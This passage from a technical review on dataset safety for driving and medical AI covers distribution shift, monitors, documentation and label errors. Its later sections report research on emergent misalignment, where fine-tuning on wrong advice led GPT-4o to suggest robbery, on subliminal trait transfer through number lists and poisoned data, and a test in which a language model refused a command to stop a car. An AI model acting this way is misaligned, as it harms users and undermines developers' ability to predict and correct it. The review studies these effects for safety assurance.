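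The drop in performance on outside data varies widely. The accuracy of the brain-tumour classifier in *A Verifiable Framework for Brain Tumor Classification* fell from 97.4% to 94.8% on an outside dataset. *NeuroPlast* reports that a skin-cancer network trained on images from Vienna found 45.2% of melanomas in its own dataset and 18.6% in images from Barcelona.

Distribution shift can reduce a network's performance more on one task than on another. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested a network that first classifies the edge of a breast lump, for example as smooth or spiky, and then estimates whether the lump is cancerous. Its AUC for classifying the edge fell from 0.95 at Duke University, where it was developed, to 0.63 and 0.70 on two outside datasets. For predicting cancer, AUC fell by an average of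 0.12 across the models they tested, and the confidence intervals overlapped, partly because the Duke test set had only 78 images.

Averages can also hide which kind of error increased. Suleman and colleagues describe a neck fracture detector that researchers tested on older patients. It still found about 85% of the fractures, but the share of fracture-free patients it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%. The drop is clear even though the new test included only 50 such patients, which means the 70% could be off by about 13 points either way.

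A good result at one new hospital doesn't show that a model will work under other conditions. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* distinguishes tests on later data, in other places, with other devices and on other populations, and argues that passing one doesn't support any claim about the others.

### An eye-screening network in Thai clinics

A Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thailand often gave no answer for an image, whereas all of the networks above answered for every image. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. The nurses photographed each patient's retina, and the system assessed the photograph.

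According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, the developers trained the network on high-resolution images, but nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Beede's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) explains that blurs and dark areas can hide the anatomy needed for a definite result, so a cautious system may label such an image "ungradable".

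Refusing a blurred image is safer than guessing, but it can leave the disease undiagnosed. The clinics sent these patients for another appointment, which somebody who can't take a second day off work may miss. The researchers changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists first reviewed the rejected images along with the patient's records. A data requirement could have addressed the cause by specifying images taken by nurses in ordinary clinic rooms, with blur and shadow as common as they are there.

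The network itself could work well in Thailand. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a trial with 7,651 patients in a national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, and specialists checked every image as a safeguard. A system can be highly accurate and still reject many images if it gives a result only when the image is good.

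### Restricting the operating conditions

The most direct defence is to exclude a condition from the ODD. In the fog calculation, this reduces fog's share of operation from 5% to zero, so the unknown detection rate no longer affects the result. A monitor then has to hand over control in fog, but the car will spend some seconds in a fog bank before the handover, so the detector must still work to some degree there.

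In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) study this problem for a car that parks itself. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and trace which conditions could cause it. They then define measurable ranges for each condition, in lux for light, centimetres per hour for rain and metres of visibility for fog. While the car drives, it compares its sensor readings with these ranges. A Bayesian network, which is a graph of linked probabilities, combines the readings with evidence about the data and the model to estimate how likely the object detector is to work correctly.

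They also refine the limits automatically from simulated drives, and one of the resulting rules is backwards. In heavy rain at speeds above 57 km/h, it places visibility up to about 2,600 metres inside the ODD and better visibility outside. This may be because few simulated drives had that combination of rain and speed. A person should review limits learned from data before a car uses them.

### Out-of-distribution detectors

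A rain sensor cannot detect a sign design that is missing from the training data. Out-of-distribution detectors are designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs without a list of conditions. They score each image by how much it differs from the training data. A simple score uses the network's confidence, and another uses the distance between the network's internal activity for the new image and for training images. Developers score some held-out familiar images, then set a threshold that, say, 95% of them fall below. The system treats any image that scores above the threshold as unfamiliar.

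Such a detector can reject familiar images and accept unfamiliar ones, and moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. With the threshold above, 5% of familiar frames raise a false alarm, which is 90 alarms a minute at 30 frames per second. The car could wait for ten alarms in a row, which takes a third of a second, or 5 metres at 15 m/s. But successive frames look almost the same, so one odd but harmless scene may set off all ten. The rate of missed unfamiliar images depends on which images the developers tested. A detector that rejects every indoor photograph may still accept a faded stop sign, so a published rate means little without a description of the unfamiliar images used in the test.

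A detector's confidence is a poor warning signal for objects it misses, because only the boxes it draws get confidence scores. Mahin and colleagues measured calibration, the agreement between a detector's confidence and the share of its boxes that are correct. For their smallest detector, the average gap between the two was 0.016 in clear weather and 0.014 at night, so its confidence looked equally trustworthy in both. Yet it found 45% of the people in the clear images and only 25% at night.

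Checking which part of an image a network uses would not have helped at the hospitals in Moffett and colleagues' study either, because the network used the right part and misclassified it. At Duke, on average, 94% of the area that most influenced the network's decision lay within the region marked around the lump, compared with 100% and 92% on the outside datasets.

As Xu objects, such detectors can't guarantee safety because they only react to a problem, but even a late warning can prevent a crash. In the earlier example, the car has to start braking 42.5 metres from the sign. At 15 m/s, it takes 2.5 seconds to reach that point from 80 metres away, so an alarm within that time is early enough if the car responds by slowing down.

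### Two different boundaries

Leaving the ODD and leaving the training distribution are separate events, and either can happen without the other:

| | Similar to the training data | Unlike the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the ODD | An ordinary roadside sign on a clear day | A sign held by a road worker, if no training image shows one |
| Outside the ODD | Heavy rain that the dataset includes but the ODD excludes because the car needs too long to brake | A snowstorm that the ODD excludes and the dataset lacks |

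The operational design domain (ODD) depends on the whole car, including its brakes, maps and legal permissions, whereas the training distribution depends only on the images that developers collected. A car therefore needs a monitor for each. An out-of-distribution detector gives no warning in heavy rain that is familiar from the training images, even though the car shouldn't be driving in it, and a rain sensor can't detect that a road worker looks unlike anyone in those images.

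The two cases also call for different follow-up. When the car leaves its ODD and hands over control, the system has worked as designed. An unfamiliar image inside the ODD suggests that the data requirements are incomplete, so the developers should save the image and find out what is missing.

### Monitoring drift without labels

One unfamiliar image is weak evidence that the world has changed. Drift monitoring compares a large batch of recent inputs with the development data, usually without labels, because people take time to produce them. Xu first compresses each image to a few numbers and then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

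MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)]

Here x and x′ are random images from one set, z and z′ are random images from the other, and k measures how similar two images are. If the sets have the same distribution, images from different sets are as similar on average as images from the same set, and the result is zero. Xu compared 1,000 images from each set, repeated the test 30 times, and treated an average p-value below 0.05 as a significant shift.

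The average p-value was 0.03 for day training images against night images, and it rose to 0.15 after Xu used an image generator to add artificial night scenes to the training data. Xu takes the rise as proof that the shift had shrunk, but the test isn't sensitive enough to prove that. Its result of 0.03 was only just significant for a difference that anyone could see in two photographs. A p-value of 0.15 means that the test found no clear difference, which is weak evidence that there was none.

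Comparing inputs also can't reveal a pure concept shift, because the "50" sign in France looks like the British one. When the inputs do change, the comparison doesn't show how the errors changed. For the fracture detector, a monitor could have detected that the patients were older, but not that false alarms would increase while the share of fractures found stayed the same.

Developers have to label a sample of new data to measure the detection rate in operation, but the sample need not be large. It could consist of 400 new frames, each containing a stop sign and taken from a separate drive. If the true detection rate is 95%, the measured rate will usually be within about two points of that, so a fall to 89% would be noticeable. Developers can use alarms from the drift monitor to decide when labeling such a sample is worth the effort.

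### Adjusting the threshold and retraining

Sometimes a network still ranks new cases well, and only its decision threshold is wrong. The chest X-ray network in *NeuroPlast*, trained on images of children in Guangzhou, fell from 97.9% accuracy to 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. It found 99.4% of the pneumonia cases but correctly cleared only 59.4% of the healthy patients. Its AUC was still 0.949, so a higher threshold might remove many of the false alarms. *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation* reports the opposite error in a detector of bleeding in the brain, which had an AUC of 0.960 on one outside dataset but found only 77.4% of the positive cases at the default threshold.

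*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather, to recover objects that the detector would otherwise miss. SR2, the limit on false detections, restricts how far developers can lower these thresholds. Developers also need labelled images from the new conditions to choose each threshold. Changing the threshold cannot recover a sign if the network produces no box for it.

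Many developers of automated driving retrain the network in a loop, which *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) calls a data flywheel. The system flags likely errors during operation, people correct the labels, and developers retrain the network and send it back to the cars. The loop works only if the error is noticed. If a car drives past a stop sign that its detector missed, the images enter the loop only if the driver brakes, the detector's output conflicts with a map, or someone reviews the recording.

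The benefit of new data can shrink quickly. In Xu's table, the first 5,000 night images raised the score by 10.1 points, and the next 15,000 added only 3.6. Artificial night images raised the day-only detector's score from 31.8% to 37.9%, but Xu had trained the image generator on 4,386 real night photographs. The method reduced labelling work, since the generated scenes could reuse the boxes from the day images, but it still required driving at night to collect real photographs.

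A different training method is a poor substitute for the missing data. *WILDS* tested three methods meant to make networks robust to shift. On tumour images from the new hospital, which had no images in the training data, they reached 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4% accuracy, against 70.3% for ordinary training. The methods did help with a dataset of online comments, where one raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 56% to 70% by giving that group more weight. However, the training data already included comments from that group.

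After retraining, developers have to repeat the earlier tests. They also need fresh verification images of the new condition, because the images that exposed the failure are now part of the training data. A regulator may also have to approve the update.

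## Dataset documentation and traceability

Dataset documentation must let an assessor establish, even a year after retraining, which images went into which set and which version of the dataset produced the network now in the car. It should also record where each image came from, why the team chose it, which camera took it, what instructions the labellers followed and whether anyone altered it. The documentation must list exclusions too, because an assessor cannot detect them from the remaining images. If someone deleted 300 blurred frames before labelling began, for example, the dataset would make the view from the car seem clearer than it is.

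### Datasheets and data cards

Manufacturers of electronic components supply a datasheet with each part, listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for datasets. Their datasheet has more than fifty questions, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The table lists the datasheet's seven headings, with invented answers for the stop-sign dataset.

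| Heading | Possible answer for the stop-sign dataset |
| --- | --- |
| Motivation | A carmaker paid for the images to train a sign detector for German roads |
| Composition | 10,000 boxed stop signs, a sample from much longer recordings |
| Collection | All drives took place between May and August |
| Preprocessing and labelling | Labellers drew boxes by hand; the team deleted blurred frames |
| Uses | Not suitable for detectors that must work in snow |
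| Distribution | Only the carmaker and its assessor may see the images |
| Maintenance | A named engineer corrects errors and keeps old versions |

The collection dates alone would prompt a reviewer to ask about winter light.

Data cards, which Pushkarna and colleagues introduced in 2022, overlap with datasheets. *MetaGAI* (2026) lists their main subjects as provenance (the origin and history of the data), collection, representativeness and ethics. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, shows a similar "dataset card" on a dataset's page. All of these describe a dataset as a whole. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) lists more detailed items to record, such as who labelled the data and when, and who set the criteria for including or excluding it. For synthetic data, the list includes the prompt and random seed, which would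 help someone regenerate the artificial rain in the stop-sign images.

### The records AMLAS adds

A datasheet can state that 400 images show heavy rain, but it doesn't explain why 400 is enough. In AMLAS, the team explains this in the written justification of the data requirements. Paterson and colleagues also call for a data generation log. It describes how and why the team collected, preprocessed and augmented the data, the problems they met, and their decisions to collect particular images. The team also keeps the results of checking the data against the requirements, and a log of the choices made in training.

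The entry below shows how these records could connect for a single image. It starts from DR3, the requirement that a box contain the whole stop sign even if something hides part of it. The other details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Requirement | DR3 |
| Image | 004217, drive 31, 14 June, 22:40 |
| Camera | Front, 1,920 pixels wide, 60° field of view |
| Selection rule | For each sign passed, the frame nearest to 40 metres |
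| Conditions | No rain, low fog, no glare, dark, 50% hidden, no damage |
| Labelling instruction | Version 3: estimate the hidden edges and include them |
| Augmentation | None |
| First label | Labeller 12: box 17 pixels wide |
| Check | Checker 4: the whole sign is about 31 pixels wide, so the box fails DR3 |
| Correction | New box, 33 pixels wide |
| Dataset version | Training set 2.1.0 has the old box, 2.2.0 the new one |
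| Model | Detector 18 learned from 2.1.0, detector 19 from 2.2.0 |

Suppose the checker examined 200 random boxes out of 10,000 and found six that failed. That is 3%, and the true share probably lies between 1.4% and 6.4%. Correcting only those six would leave about 290 faulty boxes among the other 9,800. The condition fields help the team find the rest. If the sample included 40 half-hidden signs and all six failures were half-hidden signs, their failure rate is 15%, and the team should relabel every half-hidden sign. The drive number lets a reviewer check that no nearly identical frame from drive 31 has ended up in the verification data.

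The entry should include the labelling instruction because "trained labellers" is weak evidence without it. Paterson and colleagues support DR3, which concerns signs, by stating that labellers learned to label partly hidden *vehicles* individually. This is probably a slip in an illustrative example, but a reviewer of a real safety case should ask how the labellers were taught to label partly hidden signs.

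### Versions and fingerprints

Version records let developers trace an error forwards. If labellers misread the instruction for one batch, the developers can find every dataset version that contains the batch, every network trained on those versions and every car that runs one of those networks. *From Data to Decision* (2025) describes a system that gives each dataset version a three-part number and links the version to the computation that created it.

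Someone could still edit the files without changing the number, so some systems also use a hash function to turn each file into a short string of characters that changes if even one pixel does. They then hash these strings together in stages until a single string represents the images, code, settings and finished network. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes storing that string in a distributed ledger, which makes it hard for anyone to rewrite later. An assessor who recomputes the string and gets a match knows that the files haven't changed since the developers stored it, but not whether the labels were right to begin with.

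### How well people document public datasets

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories. The study first appeared in 2023, so some pages may have improved since.

| Information | Share of datasets that provide it |
| --- | --- |
| Description of the items | 92% |
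| How the data was collected | 53% |
| Sampling, cleaning and labelling procedures | 39% |
| Dates of collection | 19% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Corrections of known errors | 0% |
| How older versions are managed | 0% |

Rondina and colleagues looked only at the download page, so a dataset documented thoroughly in a separate paper could score badly. Even so, the missing items include several of those an assessor would need most.

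More recent audits also found large gaps. *VIDS* (2026) scored four public collections of medical images against its own proposed standard, and they averaged 29% overall and 8% for provenance. Low scores were likely because the datasets weren't designed for this standard, but three of the four give no history for individual labels. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face name a training dataset in their metadata. Fewer than 8% of those models have received a "like", so many are probably experiments, and the 7.1% figure is weak evidence about companies that build safety-related systems.

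Driving datasets often lack the fields needed to check coverage. AIST, a Japanese research institute, compared about a dozen of them in *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline, 2nd revision Annex 2* (2021). It found only two that recorded both weather and time of day, and one of those had no object labels. The other, BDD100K, has 70,000 training images but annotations for only 69,863. An assessor would need to know whether the remaining 137 show nothing worth labelling or were never labelled. A newer dataset, *PAVE* (2025), has labels for lighting, weather and road surface in every frame. Its weather labels are "clear", "rain" and "snow", so a team couldn't use them to count foggy images for DR5.

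Labelling instructions are often missing too. *Thinking Like an Annotator* (Chang, Ferroni and colleagues, 2023) notes that few public datasets include them, and proposes reconstructing them by selecting typical examples of each class from the labelled data. This can recover only what the labellers did. If they skipped every hand-held stop sign, the reconstructed instructions would omit them as well, and readers could mistake the omission for a rule. Many papers also don't document how the labels were checked. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) found that about 41% of papers presenting an annotated dataset mention no method of validating the labels.

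### Measured label errors

The best recent measurements come from Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. They relabelled images from four widely used datasets of street scenes (Cityscapes and KITTI) and everyday scenes (COCO and Pascal VOC). People marked every object they could find, in three rounds, and then others drew boxes around the objects. At least 11 people judged what each box contained. Penquitt and colleagues compared the result with the original labels, both for all objects and for only those that were at least 40 pixels tall and whose class was clear. The percentages are relative to the number of original labels.

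| Dataset | Missing, all objects | Missing, large and clear | Misplaced box, all objects | Misplaced box, large and clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% | 21.0% | 9.5% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% | 7.0% | 4.1% |

Wrong classes were much rarer, at 2.6% or less in every dataset. Missing objects can mislead both training and testing.

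The 57.4% for KITTI overstates the original labellers' mistakes because it includes objects in regions they had deliberately marked "don't care". An assessor therefore needs the labelling rules to tell an error from a convention. But the much lower figures for large objects understate the problem for a stop-sign detector. With the camera in the worked entry, a sign 75 cm wide is about 16 pixels across at 80 metres and reaches 40 pixels only at 31 metres. Over most of the range that SR1 covers, signs are therefore too small to be included in the stricter count.

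Careful relabelling reduces omissions but does not eliminate them. Experts who reviewed the Cityscapes images found that the original labels omitted 11.1% of visible objects and the new labels omitted 3.8%. Software cannot yet replace careful relabelling. The best automatic method that Penquitt and colleagues tested flagged confident detections that disagreed with the existing labels. On Cityscapes it found 44% of the label errors, and 72% of its warnings were false.

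### Annotation in the car industry

*Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) examines why carmakers struggle to specify labels. It draws on the same group interviews as the study by Habibullah and colleagues on perception requirements. Of the five companies that took part, three were carmakers, one was a supplier and one sold annotation services.

One interviewee worried less about a bounding box two pixels out than about objects whose class changed from one image to the next, because "hundreds of annotation people have interpreted the specifications differently." Another asked whether labellers should guess when unsure or mark the object as unclear. Some labellers work to a time limit, and the study gives 20 seconds per image as an example.

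At a workshop with 25 people from industry, Heyn and colleagues asked participants to vote on which annotation issues mattered most. Consistency came first with five of the 31 votes (16%), three other issues received four each, and pixel precision received none. The ranking is weak evidence because consistency led by only one vote, but the lack of votes for pixel precision agrees with what people said in the interviews.

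An annotation specification for stop signs would settle in advance whether labellers should box a sign that faces away, appears on the side of a lorry or is in a road worker's hand, how small a sign they may ignore, and when to choose "unclear". Two people could then label the same 200 images independently, and their disagreements would show where the wording is still vague. Agreement wouldn't prove the labels right, since both people might be following a bad instruction.

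### What a complete record leaves open

*TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) presents 143 questions about whether a dataset's documentation mentions particular practices, and applies them to 114 datasets that include human voices. The paper stresses that a "yes" means only that the information is present, so somebody still has to judge whether the dataset itself is good enough.

A datasheet for the stop-sign dataset might accurately state that the dataset contains no hand-held signs. This helps a reviewer, who can then demand more images or a narrower ODD, but the datasheet alone doesn't make the detector miss fewer hand-held signs. If nobody had thought of hand-held signs, the team could answer all fifty-odd questions in the datasheet without mentioning them.

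Documentation can also be wrong. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) identified two text datasets whose descriptions implied that native speakers had written the material, although their methods sections contradicted this. An assessor should therefore compare a sample of entries with the images and logs behind them.

### Cost, confidentiality and supplier secrecy

The most common objection to record-keeping is the work it takes. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* provides full datasheets for only three popular datasets and uses a shorter form for the rest, because the full form took too much work. The effort is easier to justify for a single safety-related detector, and software can record the camera, time and file version automatically. The findings of Rondina and colleagues suggest that built-in fields help. All 25 datasets from Hugging Face had information about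 updates, compared with none from two of the other repositories. People still have to write down why they chose or rejected images, which is much easier at the time than years later.

Street images contain faces and number plates, and medical images come from patients. Confidentiality is a stronger reason to restrict access to the records than to avoid keeping them. A developer can publish a summary, identify labellers by number and show the full records only to an assessor. If the developer later has to delete someone's images, nobody can exactly rebuild the dataset versions that included them, so the developer should at least log how many images it deleted and which conditions they showed.

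Supplier secrecy is harder to handle. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees said that a carmaker normally sees a supplier's development details only at joint reviews on the supplier's site, because these details are intellectual property. Another said that, to show due diligence, it was "not good enough to just believe what our supplier says". Heyn and colleagues recommend closer development partnerships and shared open-source tools. An independent assessor could also inspect the records under a confidentiality agreement, and the carmaker could use a fingerprint to confirm that the assessor had seen the right version.

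If a supplier refuses even that, the carmaker can relabel a random sample of the images it has bought and estimate the error rate itself. But it can't find out which images the supplier discarded, or why, so the contract should require the selection rules and the list of exclusions before collection starts.

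## Pretrained models whose data the system developer did not choose

A carmaker can require an image supplier by contract to disclose its selection rules. It has no such contract when it downloads a general-purpose model, and it may receive the parameters without the training images and text. The carmaker then adapts the model with its own data and controls only that second dataset.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

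Pretraining is the first and largest round of training, usually on general images and text. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting parameters, θ₀, and reduces the average loss over a smaller dataset for the task. That average doesn't include the pretraining data, which affects the result only through θ₀, but θ₀ determines any behavior that the fine-tuning examples do not.

For example, suppose the supplier pretrains the toy detector, whose score is w₁ × octagon + w₂ × red, and this leaves w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.9. The carmaker then fine-tunes it on 10,000 correctly labelled stop signs, all octagonal and red. Every sign already scores 1, so the loss is zero before fine-tuning starts and neither weight changes. Even if the carmaker's dataset meets every requirement set for it, the detector gives a faded white sign a score of 0.1 and misses it.

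Developers often leave most of a large model untouched. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which several of the experiments below use, keeps each original table of parameters W and trains only a correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Such a correction can train a model to output a steering path instead of a sentence, but it can't recover a distinction that an unchanged earlier part of the network has lost. For example, if the image-processing part produces the same internal numbers for a hand-held stop sign and a red umbrella, no later part can tell them apart.

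Paterson and colleagues suggest starting the stop-sign detector from a network used in an autonomous truck, because driving scenes look alike and the truck network's parameters should be close to the ones the car needs. This is a reasonable way to save computing time, but a safety claim based on this similarity needs evidence, since a truck's camera sits higher and the network's training data was chosen to meet a truck's requirements. AMLAS requires developers to argue that any reused dataset is suitable, which a carmaker can do only if it can see the dataset.

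Pretrained models also affect detectors that developers train from scratch. Abbaspour and colleagues describe data pipelines in which vision-language models select images and other models label them. If the labelling model misses hand-held signs, the new detector learns to miss them too, even if the carmaker took every photograph itself.

### Driving models and what their maker discloses

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in images and text and outputs an action, such as the path a car should follow. Carmakers borrowed the idea from robotics. NVIDIA's Alpamayo family is a prominent current example. According to NVIDIA, Alpamayo 1.5 combines an 8.2-billion-parameter backbone, which interprets the images and text, with a 2.3-billion-parameter part that produces the action. The backbone, which has nearly four-fifths of the parameters, started as a more general model. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo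 1.5* (2026) describes the model as ready for commercial use and suited to rare, safety-critical events. Its successor appeared in August, and NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026) lists perception, planning, decision-making and automatic labelling among its uses.

The most detailed account of the data is for an earlier model in the family. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that its backbone, Cosmos-Reason, learned from 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video. It also mentions 24,700 selected video samples about driving, including reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, another company's language model. For Alpamayo-R1 itself, NVIDIA added 100,000 driving samples that mark the critical objects and explain the next action, along with material from robotics, healthcare, retail and other fields. NVIDIA has published a subset of the training and evaluation data for version 1.5.

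This is useful, but an assessor can't check DR5 with it. The totals don't show how many samples contain fog. If the published subset includes a hand-held stop sign in fog, the assessor knows that the model was trained on one, but if it doesn't, the unpublished data may still include one. The DeepSeek-R1 material adds another unknown, because that reasoning depends on whatever data DeepSeek used. Companies that gather their own recordings at least know what they hold, though outsiders mostly hear about the volume. Abbaspour and colleagues, for example, put Tesla's collection at over 9 billion miles.

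### Broad effects of wrong answers in one field

Experiments since 2025 show that fine-tuning can change a model in many more ways than the new examples suggest, so a carmaker has less reason to accept not knowing the pretraining data. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns bad behaviour in one narrow field starts to behave badly in unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on computer code with security holes.

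Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended this to advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and then asked 44 questions that had little to do with the training. A copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked how to make money quickly. Training on correct answers produced no such effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to spot when checking data by eye.

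With the dataset fixed at 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. A driving dataset with 3% careless boxes is far below both figures, and careless errors, unlike deliberately bad advice, don't all point the same way. So ordinary labelling mistakes probably won't turn a driving model malicious. Some caution is still warranted, because Wang and colleagues found that an internal feature, active on the speech of morally dubious characters, rose when only 5% of the data was bad, even though the model's answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment. They also cite earlier research in which much smaller shares of deliberately poisoned data changed a model's behaviour.

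They trace the effect to pretraining. A model pretrained on a great deal of fiction and argument can imitate many characters, they argue, and fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters that would give such answers. If so, the fine-tuning data selects a character that the pretraining data supplied. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some support by finding that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. Others attribute the effect to the intent that the data implies, or to the training process, and nobody has settled the matter.

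The size of the effect is also hard to measure. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the misaligned rate of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0.0 to 40.7 after training on risky financial data. But Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that such rates depend on the questions, the scoring threshold and the language model used as the judge. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored them on 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and dangerous content. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these barely changed. This is strong evidence that the answers cause the effect, although each model had only one run per dataset. Models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in quite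 different ways, so a single score is a poor basis for comparing them.

In the experiment closest to one on a VLA model, Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, on 1,500 pairs of a face and a racially stereotyped conversation. They then asked it about ordinary photographs, or asked general questions without a picture. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 100, where higher is worse, and they kept the worst of three answers. The average was 70.7 with photographs and 41.2 with text alone, against 1.4 for the original model on photographs. A carmaker that tested such a model only through text would underestimate the damage. They also report a score of 39.12 when just 10% of the data was harmful, but they print the same number and margin of error for a smaller LoRA correction, so one of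 the two may be a copying mistake.

None of these researchers measured steering or braking, and a model that recommends robbing banks might still drive well. But their results undermine the assumption that a developer can review driving examples and predict every behaviour that training on them will change. Further training can at least partly reverse the damage. Wang and colleagues cut the misalignment of their insecure-code model to 0.1% with fewer than 150 examples of good code, and to 0.5% with a similar number of good health answers. Gulati and Raval also reduced the problem with harmless data, but couldn't remove it.

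### Traits carried by lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait generates data unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model that trains on the data acquires the trait anyway. A careful reader would not find the trait in this data, but could find the bad answers in the data that causes emergent misalignment.

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, tested whether this changes how a model processes images. They instructed copies of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, to love cats, the colour crimson or one of 33 other things, and had each copy continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers. Each student, another copy of the same model, trained on 100,000 such lists and saw no images. Amjith and colleagues then compared how the student and the original model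 represented 160 unrelated pictures:

shift = movement of the unrelated pictures towards the trait ÷ distance between pictures with and without the trait

A shift of 100% would mean that a photograph of clouds had moved as far towards "cat" as cats are from other animals. For animals and colours, the average shift was 5.44%, but only 0.81% with 10,000 lists. Of the 56 students, 53 shifted towards their trait. For the two traits tested this way, the shift was about the same whether the teacher loved or hated the thing.

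These shifts are small and don't always affect the output. When Amjith and colleagues used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator, one cat student raised the share of cat pictures by 8.9 percentage points on one prompt, but colour students had almost no effect. Other work suggests that skills can pass from teacher to student this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on unrelated data from a teacher that was good at counting letters raised a student's accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%.

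A dataset review that checked only content would pass all 100,000 lists, because every one was correct, relevant to the exercise and free of the trait. The useful field in the record is which model generated each example, because the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites transfer between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, the fine-tuning method. Amjith and colleagues used LoRA, so their results can't refute this. The effect also appears in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so those cases don't settle the question either.

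Amjith and colleagues identified the trait of nearly every student model without seeing its training data, by translating the changes in its parameters into words. A carmaker or an assessor could try this on a model that a supplier had fine-tuned, if they also had the version from before fine-tuning. Pretraining starts from random parameters, so a pretrained model has no earlier trained version to compare it with.

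### Guidance for generative models

Paterson and colleagues state in a footnote that AMLAS chiefly concerns conventional networks, such as image classifiers, rather than generative models, such as large language models. Several groups have worked on this gap. *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines* (2024) proposes a safety scorecard for each agent. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) considers how to apply the safety-case methods of established industries to the most capable general models. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues offer safety-case templates for self-driving cars in which one network does everything from perception to control. One of the researchers works at Wayve, which develops such systems. Their method requires developers to write down each reason the argument might fail, and then to answer it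 or openly accept the remaining risk. Unknown pretraining data would be an obvious reason to include.

ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's document on AI safety, covers the behaviour of general models under the heading of value alignment. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) finds only a few short sections on it. The suggested measures include adversarial testing and "value specification", which in practice can mean telling the model in plain words how to behave. Such instructions may help, but they depend on the model to follow them, and the model's behaviour is what is in doubt.

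### Refusing, testing or containing the model

Some researchers conclude that such models should not be used in safety-critical control, at least for now. Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, argue that a manufacturer used to tracing data from collection to testing can't do so with a general model. They gave 30 commands to each of four language models in Talk2Drive, open-source software that turns a driver's spoken commands into vehicle control. One model refused an instruction to stop, and some took many seconds to answer. At 15 m/s a car travels 45 metres in three seconds, more than the 42.5 metres it needs to brake for a stop sign. *Assured autonomy* (2025) objects in principle, because these models produce plausible outputs and a safety rule without exceptions needs outputs that comply.

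This evidence is a good reason to keep those four models away from the steering, but it doesn't show that unknown data caused the problems. Slow replies have nothing to do with the dataset, and the refusal may come from the provider's safety training. Complete access to the data doesn't guarantee that developers will find a flaw, either. Zech and colleagues had every X-ray, and they still needed tests at another hospital to see that their pneumonia network depended on a shortcut.

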